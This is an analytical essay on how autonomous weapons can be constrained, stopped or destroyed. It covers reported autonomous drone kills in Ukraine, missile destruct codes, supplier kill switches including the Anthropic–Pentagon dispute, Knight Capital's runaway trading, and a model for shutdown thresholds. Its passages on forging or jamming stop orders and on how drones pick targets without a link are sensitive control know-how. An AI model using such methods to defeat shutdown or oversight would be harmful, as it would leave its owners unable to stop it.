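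More recent counts of strikes don't give a hit rate, because they leave out the drones that missed. For example, RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, reports that analysts assessed 130 medium-range drone strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. A drone that accurately hits a civilian lorry could also count as a navigation success. None of these figures shows how often a drone hit the wrong target, which an owner would need to know before letting it attack without a link.

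### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that his company's drones had killed Russian soldiers without human direction. This happened during a test in about mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that at least two soldiers died. Operating without a link was part of the test, so the drones did not need to be jammed to lose contact.

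Kokhanovskyy called the setting "Terminator Mode". AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying that "everything it sees will be killed" within the chosen area. This suggests that the setting limited where the drone could attack but did little to distinguish soldiers from anyone else who might have been there. He also said his company had not repeated the trial.

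The evidence is thin because it comes from one named source with a commercial interest in the technology, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the account. The German broadcaster ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) treats the account as a manufacturer's claim. Kokhanovskyy said the drones sent back no video, so any evidence of whom they killed must have come from another source, such as a reconnaissance aircraft or troops who reached the site. Small Wars Journal warns that attacks of this kind may leave investigators few operator logs or recordings.

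The claim is still plausible. Small Wars Journal says that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception, which would count against the claim, but this is hard to reconcile with the defence ministry's description of AI steering the final dive. Meduza reports that Fedorov has also said Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. No one has reported deaths from those tests.

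### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The second case has more physical evidence. On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported on August 24 that the drone had been operating without human control, citing Ukrainian officials, drone experts and investigators who had examined wreckage from that drone and other Molniyas.

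The drone's wreckage contained cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. A live operator is therefore very unlikely, since an operator would need to receive video from the drone and send it commands.

The evidence about targeting is less direct. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. Nvidia confirmed the identification from photographs, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). But such a module could also navigate by comparing the terrain below with stored images, or follow a target a person had chosen. The claim that the drone selected its own targets therefore depends on Ukrainian experts, who said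 they found in its code the categories of object it had learned to recognise and attack.

The New York Times reporters saw and photographed two other drones with these modules inside, but their article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. The Insider also says the modules came from other drones. It is reasonable to infer that the fatal drone had the same equipment, especially as Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones on the city since May. Outsiders can't check that inference from the published photographs.

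According to these accounts, an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software was to pick out the propane tanks. This is close to the boundary between terminal guidance and target selection. The tanks at one named petrol station might well be a "specific group" of targets under the American directive, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) and other outlets call the drone fully autonomous, which is a fair description of its flight but more debatable for its targeting.

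The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks. The immediate cause of the deaths therefore seems to have been poor navigation, and the image recognition may have worked as intended. An operator with live video might have steered past the building or called off the attack on seeing people nearby. But whoever programmed the drone had already chosen a petrol station in a city, and a working link wouldn't have helped if that person was willing to go ahead anyway.

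Bondar told the newspaper that these were the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone using an autonomous system. Bondar's April study had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U. Both statements can be true if the earlier victims survived or nobody documented their deaths, but these weapons leave so little evidence that the claim that these deaths were the first is weak.

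### Limits that need no link

An owner can restrict an unreachable weapon in advance by limiting where it may attack, for how long, what kind of target it may hit and how many times it may fire. Suppose the air base's drone searches for launchers at 30 metres per second with a camera that covers a strip 500 metres wide. It will search 54 square kilometres in an hour. If there are two civilian lorries per square kilometre and the software mistakes 1 per cent of them for launchers, then

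false targets = area searched × lorries per square kilometre × error rate.

| Limit | False targets expected |
|---|---|
| None, for one hour | 1.1 |
| Stop after ten minutes | 0.18 |
| Search one area of 5 square kilometres | 0.1 |
| Use a stricter target description, with an error rate of 0.1 per cent | 0.11 |
| Combine all three | 0.01 |

These invented numbers apply only if the drone sees each lorry once. A drone that keeps circling a small area gets a new chance to misidentify the same lorry from each angle, so an area limit also needs a time limit. The stricter description would also make the drone miss more real launchers. Carrying a single warhead limits a drone to one wrong attack, though it doesn't make a false target less likely, and a group of ten such drones could still make ten wrong attacks.

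An enemy can defeat some of these limits more easily than others. A time limit needs only an onboard clock, and a drone can't use more warheads than it carries. An area limit depends on the drone computing its position correctly. If the drone relies on satellite navigation, false signals could make it treat a town as part of the permitted area, and an enemy who is jamming the link may well be sending such signals too. Comparing the ground with stored images, as the Ukrainian ministry describes, avoids this weakness. A limit on target type depends on the classifier, which decoys and patterns can sometimes fool.

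The software also has to enforce the limits. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. Bondar interprets this as the group selecting its target autonomously. That may be wrong, because observers on the ground can't easily know what the plan was. If it is right, nothing on board kept the drones to their planned route.

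### Do limits set before launch amount to human control?

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that human control becomes an illusion once a drone is jammed, because nobody can verify what the drone saw. Only inputs from before launch then matter, and the software has learned what a category of target looks like without being shown the actual object it will hit. France's defence ministry has a more permissive standard. Rear Admiral Vincent Sebastien told AFP that a military commander always exercises "appropriate control", which varies with the system and the circumstances.

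The illusion argument seems too broad. Nobody can recall an artillery shell or get a view from it in flight, but we'd normally say that the gunners control where it goes, because they choose the place and the shell arrives before much there can change. A drone that loses its link three seconds after an operator locks it on to a launcher is much like the shell. The limits set before the link failed amount to human control in this case, provided the tracker stays on the launcher.

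Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at a French think tank, points out in the AFP report that an anti-personnel mine is autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it. The person who buries it chooses the location and limits it to one explosion, but can't control whether a soldier or a child steps on it years later. Even reliable limits on a weapon can therefore leave who is harmed to chance.

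A searching drone falls between the shell and the mine. Its owner can limit how much harm it does, but can't correct a mistaken attack that stays within those limits. If an ambulance convoy enters the area five minutes after the link fails, the drone will apply the same target description to it, whatever the operator now knows. So the time between a person's last look at the target area and the attack is probably a better guide to human control than whether the drone has a link at launch. Ten minutes might be acceptable over an empty stretch of sea, but even one minute could be too long on a road that civilians use.

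## Can the power to stop a weapon be turned against its owner?

With a working link, the owner of a searching drone could call off an attack on an ambulance convoy. But a link that carries stop orders also gives an enemy something to forge, so a stop mechanism can go wrong in two ways. In a missed stop, the owner gives the order and the weapon carries on. In a false stop, the weapon shuts down when its owner needs it, because of a fault or because an enemy sent the order. (In a provoked shutdown, by contrast, the enemy tricks the owner into giving a genuine order.)

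Suppose the air base fits its battery with a radio receiver that deactivates it on command. If the battery responds to any signal on the right frequency, headquarters will nearly always be able to stop it, but so will anyone else with a transmitter. Authentication, or checking that an order comes from the owner, makes forgery harder. It also adds ways for a genuine order to fail, since the battery may hold an old code or the officer who knows the new one may be asleep. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had not loaded one of the codes for recognising friendly aircraft, and a crew could likewise fail to load a stop code.

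The owner can also send the order over several channels. Suppose that during a raid each channel has a 5 per cent chance of failing to deliver a genuine order and a 2 per cent chance of delivering a false one, independently of the others. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general.

| When the battery stops | Chance of a missed stop | Chance of a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| The only channel carries the order | 5% | 2% |
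| Either of two channels carries it | 0.25% | 4% |
| Both of two channels carry it | 9.8% | 0.04% |
| At least two of three channels carry it | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Adding a second channel for the stop command makes either false shutdowns or failed shutdowns rarer, but makes the other more common. With a third, the owner can reduce both, but only if the channels fail independently. Three radios are little better than one against an enemy who jams them all. A radio, a buried cable and a physical switch on the battery would be much safer. An enemy can't operate that switch by radio, though it is no help with a drone in flight.

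Designers also have to decide what a weapon does when it receives no signal. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, quotes a 1958 memorandum on the US Air Force's "Fail Safe" concept, which let nuclear forces take off on a warning but not continue to their targets without a specific instruction. Under that rule, an enemy who jams the radio causes a false stop. If the aircraft instead continued until recalled, jamming would cause a missed stop. An owner who mainly fears a runaway weapon should therefore require a go-ahead, but if the main fear is interference, the weapon should keep going until it is explicitly ordered to stop.

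### A destruct command for nuclear missiles

The best-documented argument over these two errors concerns nuclear missiles. Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (*Science & Global Security*, 1990) that the United States and the Soviet Union equip their missiles so that the owner could destroy them after a mistaken launch. A 1971 agreement already obliged both countries to try to disarm or destroy any nuclear weapon they launched by accident, but Frankel found that the United States had never deployed the means to do so remotely.

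In Frankel's scheme, satellites or radar would detect the launch and alert a control centre. If nobody had authorised it, the leaders entitled to order a launch would decide whether to abort. To abort, the centre would send a code by satellite, and the missile would destroy itself if the code matched a number stored on board. Frankel calculated that a 12-watt satellite transmitter would be powerful enough. The main costs would be deploying the satellites and modifying the re-entry vehicles that carry the warheads.

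Disarming the warhead in flight would have been cheaper and simpler, but Frankel thought it insufficient because the target country would still see the missile coming and might retaliate. He wanted the destruction to be visible. A conventional explosion might not convince the other side, because the launching country could stage one without harming the warhead, so he also considered a very small nuclear explosion in space, whose X-rays the other side could detect. Autonomous weapons can pose a milder version of this problem, since an enemy who sees an armed drone approaching can't tell that its owner has just deactivated its warhead.

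### Why test missiles have what operational missiles lack

The United States already destroys its own missiles in flight when tests go wrong. For each Minuteman III test, the Air Force takes a missile from its operational fleet of about 400, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Conducts Unarmed ICBM Launch as Trump Ponders Nuclear Tests*. A test squadron installed a command destruct system on one such missile to meet safety requirements, Geoffroy reports in *Vandenberg successfully launches Minuteman III*. On November 1, 2023, the unit in charge of a launch from California used such a system to end an unarmed missile's flight over the Pacific after an anomaly, according to Space Launch Delta 30's *Minuteman III Test Provides Vital Data Before Termination*. The War Zone's *Minuteman III Ballistic Missile Ordered To Destroy Itself During Test Launch* mentions another terminated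 flight in 2018.

A stop mechanism that is sensible in a test can be frightening in a war, even if it is equally reliable in both. In a test, a missile that fails to stop could hit people, while a false stop wastes one missile. In a nuclear war, a false stop that worked on every missile would leave the country without the weapons it relied on to deter an attack.

The tests also prove only part of what Frankel proposed. Safety officers watch a test missile from the moment it leaves the ground and are ready to destroy it. After an unexpected launch, someone would first have to establish that it was unauthorised. Frankel thought this could easily take longer than the missile's engines burn, so he needed satellites to reach the warheads in space.

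### What if the enemy learns the code?

The US military opposed destruct mechanisms on nuclear missiles mainly because an enemy might trigger them. General Thomas Power led Strategic Air Command, which operated American nuclear bombers and missiles. He said a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let agents with inside knowledge "dud" the weapon. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes him and the journalist Eric Schlosser, who wrote that the command refused to put destruct systems on operational missiles because the Soviets might find a way to detonate them all in flight.

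Frankel's first reply concerned guessing. The code would be a random string of 32 ones and zeros, which allows about 4.3 billion possibilities, and the missile would accept only a limited number of attempts. The chance of a successful guess is

chance = attempts allowed ÷ possible codes.

With 100 attempts, this is about one in 43 million. Each extra digit in the code would halve it.

An enemy might instead intercept the code when the owner replaced it, which would have to happen periodically. Frankel proposed combining each new code with a secret random key held only by the missile field and the control centre. The result has a 1 wherever the digits of the code and the key match and a 0 wherever they differ. For example, the code 011010 and the key 110110 give 010011, and an eavesdropper would hear only this result. The control centre applies the same rule to 010011 and the key to recover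 011010.

Spies were harder to deal with. Frankel suggested storing codes for different missiles in different places, so that one theft would not compromise the whole arsenal. He also suggested splitting each code so that a thief would need pieces from two or more centres. If any two pieces out of three were enough to rebuild a code, the owner could lose one and still stop the missile. But he accepted that nobody could eliminate the risk of espionage. McGeorge Bundy, a former US national security adviser, had told him that a president would want to hear that there was no risk.

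To offer that assurance, Frankel added a second code that would permanently switch off the destruct mechanism. The mechanism would stay active in peacetime and during a crisis. Once the president had irrevocably decided to launch, the control centre could send the disable code, making a stolen destruct code worthless. The owner would accept some risk of a false stop in peacetime, when a mistaken launch was the main worry, and give up the ability to stop the missile once war had begun.

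This answer is ingenious, but a rogue officer who had the disable code could make an unauthorised missile unstoppable, which is why Frankel wanted to keep the code high in the chain of command. The idea would also work poorly at the air base. The crew could lock out remote stop orders when a raid began, but friendly aircraft may be returning during the raid, and that is when the battery is most likely to need stopping.

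Frankel concluded that there was no "scientific, cryptographic, or logical basis" for rejecting the system on national security grounds. That seems too strong. The retired submarine commanders he consulted were uneasy mainly because the mechanism would make the weapons more complex and less reliable, and better codes would not reduce that concern. A faulty receiver could destroy a missile without enemy interference, and Frankel did not estimate how often this would happen.

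The ability to abort might also make leaders more willing to launch. Frankel estimated that leaders who fired in response to a warning would have about 20 more minutes to establish whether the attack was real. He acknowledged the argument that a president might then "play chicken" with nuclear weapons, but thought the previous 40 years made this unlikely. The temptation would be greater with conventional weapons, because the stakes are lower. A commander who trusts the stop button may well switch a battery to automatic mode sooner.

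### What the US government decided

A US government committee chaired by the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick examined the idea from 1990 to 1992. Its study group on remote destruction considered fitting devices to nuclear missiles and bombs, according to the *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) from NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear risks. The summary lists the group's five options as passive, active enable, active destruct, bi-national and open source. The government has never published the committee's recommendations on them.

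The same committee looked at coded locks for missiles on submarines, and the government did act on those. According to NTI, the work was finished in 1996 or 1997. Frankel had observed that locks would cost much less than a destruct system. Locks also involve no signal that an enemy could send after launch.

Former senator Sam Nunn wanted all nuclear powers to adopt the destruct proposal, Cole (2001) reported in *Strategic Weapons*. In *Choices For U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, a presentation from the research organisation RAND, Mosher (2004) included it among ten ways to reduce the risk of accidental or unauthorised use. Mosher recommended starting consultations immediately but placed deployment five to seven years into the plan. There is no public sign that this happened, and NTI writes in a policy paper that nobody can recall a nuclear ballistic missile once it has been fired.

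Congress ordered a second review in 2022, which the Biden administration finished shortly before leaving office. Berghofer wrote in October 2025 that the Trump administration had said nothing publicly about it. As far as the public record shows, the United States has chosen to make unauthorised launches harder but not to make missiles stoppable after launch. We don't know whether the reason was fear of a stolen code, cost, or something still classified.

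### Always and never

Nuclear planners address the two errors with a rule that a weapon must always work when authorised and never work otherwise. Berghofer quotes the first review's version of this rule, which includes both assurance against unauthorised use and "timely, reliable execution when authorised".

A permissive action link serves the "never" half of the rule. It is an electronic lock inside a nuclear weapon that opens only with a closely held code. The United States began fitting these locks to its weapons overseas in the 1960s. Frankel says their purpose is to separate possession of a weapon from permission to use it, so that a thief or disloyal officer who held a bomb could not set it off.

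The lock works against the "always" half, because a legitimate crew that doesn't receive the code can't use the weapon. This is a particular concern on submarines, which can be hard to reach by radio. The retired commanders Frankel spoke to opposed locks even more than destruct mechanisms. Once a missile had left the submarine, they were no longer responsible for it, whereas a lock could prevent them from firing at all.

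The US Air Force also requires software safeguards that make it far easier to inhibit a nuclear launch than to enable one, according to the Arms Control Association. The design therefore accepts a higher risk of blocking a valid launch, whereas after launch it accepts the risk of failing to stop a missile that should be stopped. This difference is reasonable if officials can usually correct a delayed launch but cannot safely control a destruct signal.

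A coded lock could also help with autonomous weapons. An air-defence crew couldn't enter a code for every incoming missile, but they could enter one at the start of each shift, and a captured battery would stop working when the code expired. But a lock wouldn't prevent a malfunction. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had permission to use their weapon, so a lock would have opened for them.

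### Crew or commander?

The battery's crew can cut its power in seconds without any code. But they see the display that may have misled them, and an enemy who overruns their position controls the switch. Their commander can compare several batteries and check when friendly aircraft are due, but needs a link to each battery.

Frankel's rule was to keep the power to launch missiles separate from the power to destroy them, except among those entitled to decide on a launch. If the president delegated launch authority, the authority to destroy would go with it. This separation is useful for the air base because an officer who has ordered a mistaken shot may be slow to admit it. A second officer with independent authority to hold fire could stop the next shot.

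The number of people needed to stop the battery could also depend on how long the stop lasts. The base might let either the crew or the commander hold fire for two minutes, but require both to agree before deactivating the battery. A brief hold gives them time to check whether something is wrong. It could still be fatal during a missile attack, so the base should watch for an enemy who has learned to trigger several holds in a row.

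### When a supplier can cut the service

A supplier often understands its product's faults better than the buyer does, which is an argument for letting it intervene, but its interests may differ from the buyer's. Ukraine encountered this problem with Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Ukrainian forces use it for communications and to control some drones. In 2022, Ukraine attempted a sea-drone attack on the Russian fleet near Crimea, where Starlink was not active, and Musk refused a request to extend the service there. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally said that Musk had thwarted the attack by ordering Starlink switched off, but Isaacson later corrected this.

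In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a shutdown of Starlink in parts of Ukraine, including the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in autumn 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The difference between a shutdown and a lack of coverage matters to a buyer, because a commander can plan around an area that has never had coverage, but a sudden cut could strand drones already on their way.

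In March 2025, after the United States paused military aid to Ukraine, European politicians asked whether Washington could remotely disable their countries' American-made F-35 fighters. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme denied that the jet had a kill switch. Even if that is true, buyers depend on the United States for spare parts and software updates, and withholding those would slowly ground the aircraft. Buyers would have more time to respond than after a remote command, but the loss of support might be just as hard to overcome.

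### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude AI models, has brought supplier control before the courts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or for mass spying on Americans. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and in March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.

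On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was such a risk. The firm also reports that a federal court in California had found in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

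On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the decision conflicts with the Californian one and gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The petition seems to have been undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse bases this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

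The appeals ruling supports treating a supplier's influence as a possible source of false stops. But the court upheld the department's judgement about a risk without finding that Anthropic had disabled a weapon or would do so. A supplier can also have a contract that forbids a use without the technical ability to prevent it, or the ability without the contract. If the military runs a model on its own isolated computers, for example, the supplier may be unable to switch it off but can still object to how the military uses it.

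The Pentagon's order to remove Anthropic's products shows how hard it can be to stop using a supplier's product quickly. The order required removal as soon as practical but allowed up to 180 days, presumably because removing the software overnight would have disrupted work that relied on it. During that time, the Pentagon would remain exposed to the influence it distrusted.

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 bars companies from disabling AI models the military has deployed. This reduces the risk that a supplier will stop a weapon wrongly, but it also makes it more likely that a faulty weapon will keep operating if the company is the first to discover a dangerous fault. The military could limit that risk by requiring suppliers to report faults immediately and giving a named officer, rather than the supplier, the authority to stop the weapon within minutes of a report.

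### Destroying a weapon to keep it from the enemy

An owner may also destroy a weapon that has stopped, to prevent an enemy from studying or using it. In May 2011, US commandos raiding Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan blew up one of their helicopters after it crashed. The helicopter had secret stealth features but was no danger to anyone. The explosion left the tail largely intact, and Pakistan kept it for about three weeks before returning it.

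In October 2024, a Russian fighter shot down a Russian S-70 Okhotnik, a large stealth drone, over Ukrainian-held territory near Kostiantynivka. Russia did not explain why, but the most likely reason is that its operators had lost control of the drone and wanted to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. Ukrainian forces recovered the wreckage anyway and examined its electronics.

Both attempts stopped the enemy from getting a working machine but left valuable pieces behind. A destruct mechanism that protects secrets has to reach the parts that contain them, whereas one that only stops an attack can leave most of the weapon intact. If the main secret is the software, erasing the memory may be better than an explosion because it is less likely to hurt anyone nearby. Erasing the memory doesn't protect secrets in the physical design, such as the shape of a stealth aircraft.

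The memory may also contain the stop codes. If every battery used the same code, an enemy who captured one battery could learn how to switch off all the others. Giving each battery its own code would limit the damage to the captured battery.

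## When is shutdown better than continued human control?

An owner with a reliable stop command still has to decide when to give it. The weapon may kill friendly forces or civilians if the owner waits too long, but people may also die if the owner shuts it down too early and leaves them undefended.

Scharre concentrates on the danger of waiting in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. He argues that the consequences of a failure depend on how much damage the weapon can do before someone corrects it. A powerful warhead, a high rate of fire, plenty of ammunition and a long range all increase that damage, and so does delay. A fault that identical weapons share multiplies it. In simplified form,

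wrong engagements = wrong shots per minute × minutes until someone intervenes × weapons with the same fault.

Suppose the battery at the air base fires at a wrong target three times a minute and the crew takes two minutes to stop it. That makes six wrong engagements, or 60 if ten batteries have the same fault and the same delay. If each battery carries 16 interceptors, the total can't exceed 160 however slow the crews are. It would probably be lower in practice, because there would be too few friendly aircraft to fire at.

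Scharre compares four weapons that could use the same radar-seeking sensor. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, so it has little time to find a wrong radar. The Israeli Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. Each can hit only one radar. A reusable drone that carried several missiles and fired them without approval could repeat its mistake until it ran out of missiles. If an operator had to approve each launch, the drone might still hit one wrong radar, but the operator could then refuse further launches.

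This is a good argument for keeping a human in the loop, but it is less helpful to a crew that has already intervened and must decide whether to leave the battery running. Scharre accepts that doing without a weapon carries its own risk, but he doesn't explain how to weigh that against the risk of using it. He was also writing in 2016, when by his account autonomous weapons generally did not exist. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that autonomous drones have since reportedly killed soldiers and civilians in Ukraine.

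### What delay cost Knight Capital

Financial firms have more experience of fast automatic systems going wrong. On August 1, 2012, a software fault cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. The fault ran for about 45 minutes while staff tried to fix it, according to the stock-market regulator's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (SEC, 2013).

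Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades, and nobody had tested the function since. When the eighth server began using the function again, it didn't detect that customers' orders had already been filled and kept sending more, turning 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

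People had several chances to stop it. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw an unusually large shareholding build up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. Technicians then looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. To try to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those as well.

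Knight lost about $10 million for each minute the fault ran. If the loss grew evenly, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have saved about $400 million. Disconnecting it would also have caused fairly little disruption, since the router handled only about 1 per cent of trading in US-listed shares and customers could presumably have used other brokers. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

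Stopping a system usually takes much less time than understanding it. Scharre recounts that at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, automatic safeguards stopped the chain reaction within seconds, but the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open. The core still needed cooling, so the shutdown did not end the emergency, but engineers brought it under control without any deaths. Battery crews could make Knight's mistake by reloading older software on every battery while all of them could still fire. Holding fire before looking for the fault would be safer, provided no missiles were on the way.

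### Why a market can pause more safely than a battery

A five-second pause in trading seems to have helped during the flash crash of May 6, 2010. At 2:45:28 pm, software at the Chicago exchange operator CME paused trading in a contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Prices then steadied and began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The selling program that regulators blamed for starting the crash kept running until 2:51, so the market recovered without anyone switching it off.

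CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving traders time to place new orders. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports its claim. The recovery was incomplete. FIA, a futures-industry body, reported that far fewer orders were still waiting in the market than before the crash. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event. Regulators later added circuit breakers that halt trading in individual shares.

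The comparison with war fails mainly because war has no arbiter who can call "time out", as Scharre writes. During a five-second pause, a missile flying at 850 metres per second would come more than four kilometres closer. A missile strike also can't be cancelled afterwards, as exchanges can do with some obviously mistaken trades. Knight should have disconnected early because it had little to lose. The air base may have a great deal to lose, and any rule for shutting down its battery has to account for that possible loss.

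### A threshold for shutting down

The following illustrative model uses invented numbers. It compares the expected harm to the air base over the next hour if the crew keeps the battery running under supervision with the expected harm if they switch it off.

- q is the chance that the battery is faulty or compromised.
- a is the loss from its wrong engagements if it is.
- h is the share of that loss that human supervisors prevent.
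- r is the loss caused by supervisors' delays and mistaken vetoes.
- D is the loss from having no defence.

The crew should shut the battery down if

q(1 − h)a + r > D.

The left side is the expected cost of keeping the battery running. It combines the wrong engagements that supervisors fail to stop with the missiles that get through because supervisors were slow or refused a good shot. The two sides are equal when

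q = (D − r) ÷ ((1 − h)a).

Suppose a is 10, r is 0.2 and D is 0.7. If supervisors prevent half of the loss from wrong engagements, the crew should shut the battery down once the chance of a fault exceeds 10 per cent. If they prevent 90 per cent of it, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. The threshold therefore depends heavily on the quality of supervision, which no experiment has measured for a real crew under attack.

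The threshold also depends on how many missiles are coming. A mistaken veto does little harm when there are almost none, so r in the table varies in proportion to D.

| Situation | D | r | Threshold if supervisors prevent half the loss | Threshold if they prevent nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1% | 5% |
| Moderate attack | 0.7 | 0.2 | 10% | 50% |
| Heavy attack | 2.8 | 0.8 | 40% | Never shut down |

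On a quiet night, even a small suspicion of a fault justifies switching the battery off. Under heavy attack, a crew with good supervisors should keep it running even if they are sure it is faulty. But a heavy attack also leaves supervisors less time for each decision, so a crew that prevents nine-tenths of the loss in a moderate attack may prevent only half in a heavy one. The probability of a fault above which shutdown is better would then fall from 50 to 40 per cent, even though the base needs its defence more.

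The crew could also leave the battery in automatic mode and not intervene. Supervision is better than that only if the wrong engagements it prevents outweigh the protection it loses, that is, if qha exceeds r. In the moderate attack, with supervisors who prevent half the loss, this requires q to be above 4 per cent. The crew should therefore leave the battery alone when q is below 4 per cent, supervise it between 4 and 10 per cent, and shut it down above 10 per cent.

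Supervision can be the best choice only if h is greater than r ÷ D, meaning that supervisors prevent a larger share of the harm from wrong shots than the share of protection they lose. Supervisors who vetoed shots at random would block both in equal proportion and add nothing. In this example r ÷ D is 29 per cent, so if supervisors prevented only a quarter of the harm from wrong shots, the crew would do better at any level of suspicion to leave the battery in automatic mode or switch it off.

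The model assumes that a faulty battery still shoots down enemy missiles. The Patriot that destroyed the Tornado in 2003 may well have been able to, since its problem was misclassifying aircraft. If a faulty battery stops no missiles at all, the base loses its protection whenever there is a fault, whether or not the crew switches the battery off. The condition for shutting down becomes

q((1 − h)a + D) + (1 − q)r > D.

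The threshold for the moderate attack then falls from 10 to 9 per cent, or from 50 to 33 per cent with good supervisors. The second drop is larger because good supervisors can veto a wrong shot but can't make a broken battery hit a missile.

The Patriot at Dhahran in 1991 had the opposite problem to the one that shot down the Tornado. It did not fire, so a was zero and leaving it on did no extra harm. Switching it off was worthwhile only because a restart would have repaired it. The model leaves out repairs, and including them can make a brief shutdown much more attractive than a long one. If a restart takes 90 seconds, the base loses one-fortieth of an hour's protection, or about 0.02 in the moderate attack. If the restart has an even chance of clearing the fault and supervisors would otherwise prevent half the loss, restarting is worthwhile when q is above about 0.7 per cent. This calculation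 averages the danger over the hour, so a crew that could see a missile approaching should wait before restarting.

A hostile takeover could be much worse than a malfunction because the enemy would choose the targets. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) describes an enemy seizing control of an autonomous weapon as the worst result of a cyber-attack. If a takeover would cause three times as much harm as a malfunction and supervisors could prevent only a fifth of that harm, a 2 per cent chance of a takeover would be enough to justify shutdown in the moderate attack.

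### How likely is it that the battery is faulty?

The crew can't look up q on a display, but they can estimate how much a mistaken shot should raise it. Suppose they thought that afternoon that the battery had a 1 per cent chance of being faulty. Over an evening, a faulty battery has a 30 per cent chance of shooting at a friendly aircraft, and a sound one has a 0.5 per cent chance because people and identification equipment also make mistakes. After one such shot,

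q = (0.01 × 0.3) ÷ (0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.005) = 38 per cent.

In a moderate attack, this is well above the threshold for a crew whose supervisors prevent half the loss, but below the threshold for a crew whose supervisors prevent 90% of it.

The answer depends heavily on the starting estimate, and people are bad at estimating rare failures. Scharre recalls that the physicist Richard Feynman, investigating the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, found that NASA staff put the chance of losing a shuttle anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher estimates and the managers the lower ones. If the crew had started from 1 in 100,000, the same mistaken shot would raise q only to 0.06 per cent, and they would keep the battery running in all three situations in the table.

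NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions after Challenger, which suggests that the engineers were closer to the truth. People who buy and sell a weapon have similar reasons to be optimistic about it. A crew should probably give more weight to estimates from those who test and maintain the battery, and should be suspicious of any estimate so low that it barely changes after a shot at a friendly aircraft.

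### When destruction is worth the loss

If deactivation always worked, destroying a weapon would gain its owner nothing except protection for its secrets. But stop commands can fail, particularly when they pass through the software that is causing the problem. Let f be the chance that deactivation fails, L the loss if it does, and V the value of the weapon. Destruction is the better choice if

f × L > V.

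V includes the weapon's price and the protection its owner will lose before a replacement arrives. The table uses the same invented units as before.

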